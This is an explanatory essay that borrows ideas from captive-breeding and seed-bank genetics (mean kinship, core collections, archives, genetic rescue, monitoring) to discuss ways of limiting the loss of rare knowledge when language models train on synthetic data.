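The kinship of two animals is the chance that a gene copy from one and a gene copy from the other descend from the same ancestral copy. An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with the whole population. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* explains that this is high for over-represented animals and low for those from rare founder lines, so breeders favour animals with low values. If f is the average kinship in the population, the expected heterozygosity is

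H = H₀(1 − f).

*Breeding Strategies to Optimize Effective Population Size in Low Census Captive Populations* (Ojeda-Marín, Cervantes and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work described minimising the average kinship of offspring as the best way to limit losses of genetic diversity. *Optimizing mating strategies to maximize genetic diversity in the mhorr gazelle* used simulations to compare plans that minimised only the offspring's kinship with plans that also gave the parents' kinship a weight of 1%. Including the parents' kinship raised the effective population size significantly, but only from the fifth generation onwards.

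For training data, a developer could replace kinship with a similarity score Kᵢⱼ between samples i and j, and choose sampling weights cᵢ that minimise

Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ.

If K is 1 for two copies of the same item and 0 otherwise, this sum equals Σp², so minimising it maximises heterozygosity.

Unfortunately, errors are rare too. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pages cover one subject, 99 cover another, and one is gibberish. The weights that minimise the sum give each kind a third of the total, so the gibberish becomes 333 times as common. A gazelle from a rare line has at least survived, but a page may be unusual because it is wrong.

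Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, avoid this by sampling several answers to each candidate question and keeping the questions on which the answers disagree moderately. Little disagreement means that the model has nothing to learn or is confidently wrong, while a great deal suggests that the question is too hard for it. Another solution would be to track actual descent by recording the human source of each generated sample and favouring sources with few descendants. This would not reward oddness, but it requires records that most web text lacks.

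Nobody appears to have tested kinship weights in a chain of language models. The closest evidence is from *ForTIFAI* (2025), which changes the training loss so that the model ignores tokens it already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The method compares each token with the model's predictions rather than with other samples, so the result supports favouring unusual data in general but not the kinship formula.

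### Core collections

Seed banks often hold more samples than breeders can grow and compare. In the 1980s the plant scientist Otto Frankel proposed the core collection, a small subset that curators choose to cover as much of the variation as possible. Random sampling is a poor way to choose this subset because it tends to miss rare items. In a text corpus, a random set of k documents misses an item of frequency p with probability of about e^(−kp), so a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-million item takes about three million documents. A curator who knows what to look for needs at most one document per item.

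A network may not learn an item from one copy, so a core collection for training also has to repeat its contents in varied wording. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the closest example, a corpus called SYNTH. SYNTH starts from 58,698 articles, most of them from the list of "vital articles" that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Models wrote 100 training examples from each passage, and the developers trained new models only on those examples.

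The largest of these, with 13 billion weights, declined to describe about 20% of the subjects in the collection. When it answered, 82% of its checkable statements were correct. On 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the collection, it declined 67% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 62%. A web-trained model that uses about as many weights at a time declined only 7% of the outside subjects and was 81% accurate.

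The collection therefore did little for knowledge outside it. In a training loop, declining to answer is still better than guessing, because a refusal adds no false dates to the next dataset. SYNTH's developers encouraged this by making a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

A core collection can also lose its effect in a larger dataset. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes short training runs on a model with 235 billion weights, in which rewritten versions of factual pages made up 5% to 10% of the tokens. When the developers put such pages into a much larger corpus for longer runs, factual knowledge did not improve as expected, and some scores were lower than in the short runs. The report suggests the cause was the lower relative frequency of individual facts. *It's All Training* cites a similar result by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which mixing seven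 parts junk with one part useful text cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. In the copying model, a fixed number of copies is enough at any dataset size, but networks may need more copies as the rest of the data grows.

### Gene banks

Like frozen seed, an archive of human text does not drift. An archive of random documents misses rare items with the probability just given, but the items it contains stay available no matter how many models lose them. The documents need dates because text from before ChatGPT's launch is almost entirely human, while the origin of later text is often uncertain. The experiments on accumulation show that keeping original data prevents rapid decline in language models, although most of those experiments measured average loss.

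An archive can also help a developer judge new data. The contamination detector by Myakala and colleagues compares a new corpus with a sample of text from before generative AI. It measures how far the two differ in the variety of words, how quickly phrase frequencies fall off, and how much several small models disagree about the text. Repetitive human writing, such as contracts and clinical notes, can resemble model output on these measures. With a naive threshold, false alarms were four times as common as intended. Better calibration brought them close to the intended rate. A developer who deletes too much flagged text could still remove rare human genres.

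Archives fail if nobody uses them or if they fill with model output unnoticed, as happened to the population in Gilestro's simulation that used its own collapsed output as its reference. They can also shrink when copyright claims lead to removals from public datasets. They also go out of date, as in Le's experiment, where models kept naming cities that people had left.

### Fewer copies between a model and its sources

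Genetic variation is lost per generation, not per year, so breeders can slow the loss by breeding from older animals or from frozen sperm. *Optimum contribution selection for animal breeding and conservation* gives the limit on the yearly rise in average kinship for a target effective size Nₑ as

1/(2NₑL),

where L is the generation interval in years. With an effective size of 100, kinship may rise by 0.5% per generation, or 0.1% per year if a generation lasts five years.

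For a developer, the number of copying steps between a model and human text matters more than the number of models. If ten successive models each train on the previous one's output, the tenth is ten steps from human text, but it is only one step away if each model trains on new rewrites of the original documents. With a rewriter that keeps 81% of facts, a fact from a single document would have a 12% chance of reaching the tenth model in the first case and an 81% chance in the second.

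Most training sets mix human text with text at various distances from it. If a share g is human and the rest comes from the previous model, the average number of copying steps settles at

(1 − g)/g.

This is one step when 50% of the text is human, nine at 10% and 99 at 1%. This is also why a bias that each generation adds builds up to the same multiple, as in the earlier calculation for regression.

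Experiments that replace all the data show more damage with each generation, and Liu and colleagues found that fine detail declined gradually when they rephrased notes five times. Neither kind of experiment compares long and short chains that end with equally capable models. Returning to the original text could also discard useful material that intermediate models added, such as a correct proof or a clearer explanation. A developer could keep that material if a verifier can check it.

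### Genetic rescue

In 1995 wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas into Florida, where the panthers had become few and inbred. The population then grew. Geneticists call this genetic rescue. The counterpart in model training is to add human data on subjects the model is starting to lose.

Suppose a subject makes up a share w of human text, and an item with overall frequency p appears only in that subject. The item's frequency within the subject is p/w, so m samples from the subject contain mp/w copies on average instead of mp. If p is one in 10,000 and w is one tenth, 1,000 samples from the subject have a 63% chance of containing the item at least once, compared with 10% for 1,000 samples from all human text.

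Gilestro simulated this with 1,000 items in ten topics. When the whole budget of real data went to one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived. When the same budget covered all ten topics evenly, 7% did.

Aimed data can still save fewer items overall than data spread evenly. If the nine neglected topics lost all their rare items, aiming would save about 5% of the total, compared with 7% from even spreading. Aiming helps when some topics are safe without extra data, or when some matter much more than others.

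Luo and colleagues found that training on synthetic data can affect topics very differently. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems and estimated its mastery of separate skills. The model improved on questions about money but got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was already weak, a difference that an average score could have hidden.

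They then generated new problems aimed at the weak skills and had a stronger model check the answers. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 72.9% on four reasoning tests after training with this method, up from 71.1% before training. It averaged 71.5% with freely generated problems, 71.9% with human data and 72.0% with lightly edited human text. The gain is small but in the expected direction. The method is only partly a genetic rescue, because the aimed problems were synthetic and the stronger model added outside knowledge.

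*It's All Training* reports a larger gain from human sources. The developers rewrote about 93 million tokens of telecommunications articles and standards into 460 million tokens, then fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model on the rewritten text. Its score on a telecommunications test rose from 42% to 57%. But the model had never been good at the subject, so this shows that targeted data can teach a topic, not that it can reverse a loss caused by recursive training.

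Rescue can fail if it starts too late or adds too few documents. If networks need a minimum number of exposures to learn a fact, a few extra documents will delay its loss but not prevent it. Someone must also notice that a subject is declining before they can rescue it.

### Monitoring

Average test loss is a poor way to detect that a model is forgetting rare facts. Suppose rare facts account for 0.1% of the tokens in a test, and a model now gives those tokens a third of their former probability. The loss on each of those tokens rises by 1.1 nats, but the average over the whole test rises by only 0.001. Heterozygosity is just as insensitive to the loss of rare alleles.

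A test of 1,000 rare facts would easily reveal a fall in a model's recall from 80% to 70%, because the sampling error at 80% is only about 1.3 percentage points. Xie and Hu list falling performance on rare names and subjects among the early signs of collapse, along with lower entropy and fewer distinct phrases. They propose thresholds that would trigger a return to an earlier model.

In Liu and colleagues' study of hospital notes, for example, classifiers trained on rephrased notes predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as classifiers trained on the originals. But their scores were 4% to 10% lower when the task was to assign diagnostic codes from a list of 8,000. Testing only the broad predictions would have missed this loss.

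Developers should both question the model and count how often its output mentions each item. Questioning requires less sampling, because a 95% chance of finding an item of frequency p in free output takes about 3/p samples. But questions alone would miss a case like the minor composer, whom a model can describe correctly when asked but otherwise hardly ever mentions. For networks that smooth, measuring the probability of the correct answer is also more informative than checking whether the answer is still possible.

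The panel of 1,000 monitored facts must not get any special protection. If a developer adds extra documents about those facts, they will survive, and the panel will no longer measure how well other facts survive.

### Evidence for each remedy and the need for a list

The table ranks the remedies from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main gap | Needs a list? |
|---|---|---|---|
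| Archives of human text | Tested in language models over several generations | Most tests measured average loss | No |
| Equal contributions through rewriting | Tested in language models, mostly for one round | Survival of details over many rounds | No |
| Core collections | Tested in language models for one round | Little protection outside the collection | Yes |
| Targeted rescue | Tested in language models for weak skills and subjects; only simulated for rare items | Recovery after recursive training | Yes |
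| Fewer copying steps | Tested indirectly, mostly in small models | No comparison at equal capability | No |
| Minimising mean kinship | Derived only; a related training loss worked in language models | Telling rare truths from errors | No |

Monitoring also needs a list, so three of the methods depend on someone deciding in advance what a model should know. Protecting a million facts, each in 100 versions of 200 tokens, would take 20 billion tokens, or only 2% of a trillion-token dataset. Choosing and checking the facts would probably be harder than fitting them into the dataset.

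Wikipedia's editors chose most of the articles used for SYNTH. The developers added thousands more on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps they had found in their own tests. They acknowledge that the resulting selection favours what matters to English-speaking contributors, and that this also suits the standard benchmarks. If people from the same culture choose both the articles and the tests, the tests will miss much of what the selection leaves out.

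The panel for monitoring could avoid most of this problem, because a developer can draw it at random from a dated archive without judging each fact. A protected list requires judgement, and developers know too little about most subjects to write it alone. Librarians, specialists and speakers of smaller languages could nominate material, and publishing the list would let others point out what is missing. Random draws also reproduce the archive's imbalances, so a mostly English archive will yield mostly English facts. Drawing separately from each language or field would help, but someone still has to choose the categories and decide each one's share of the panel.
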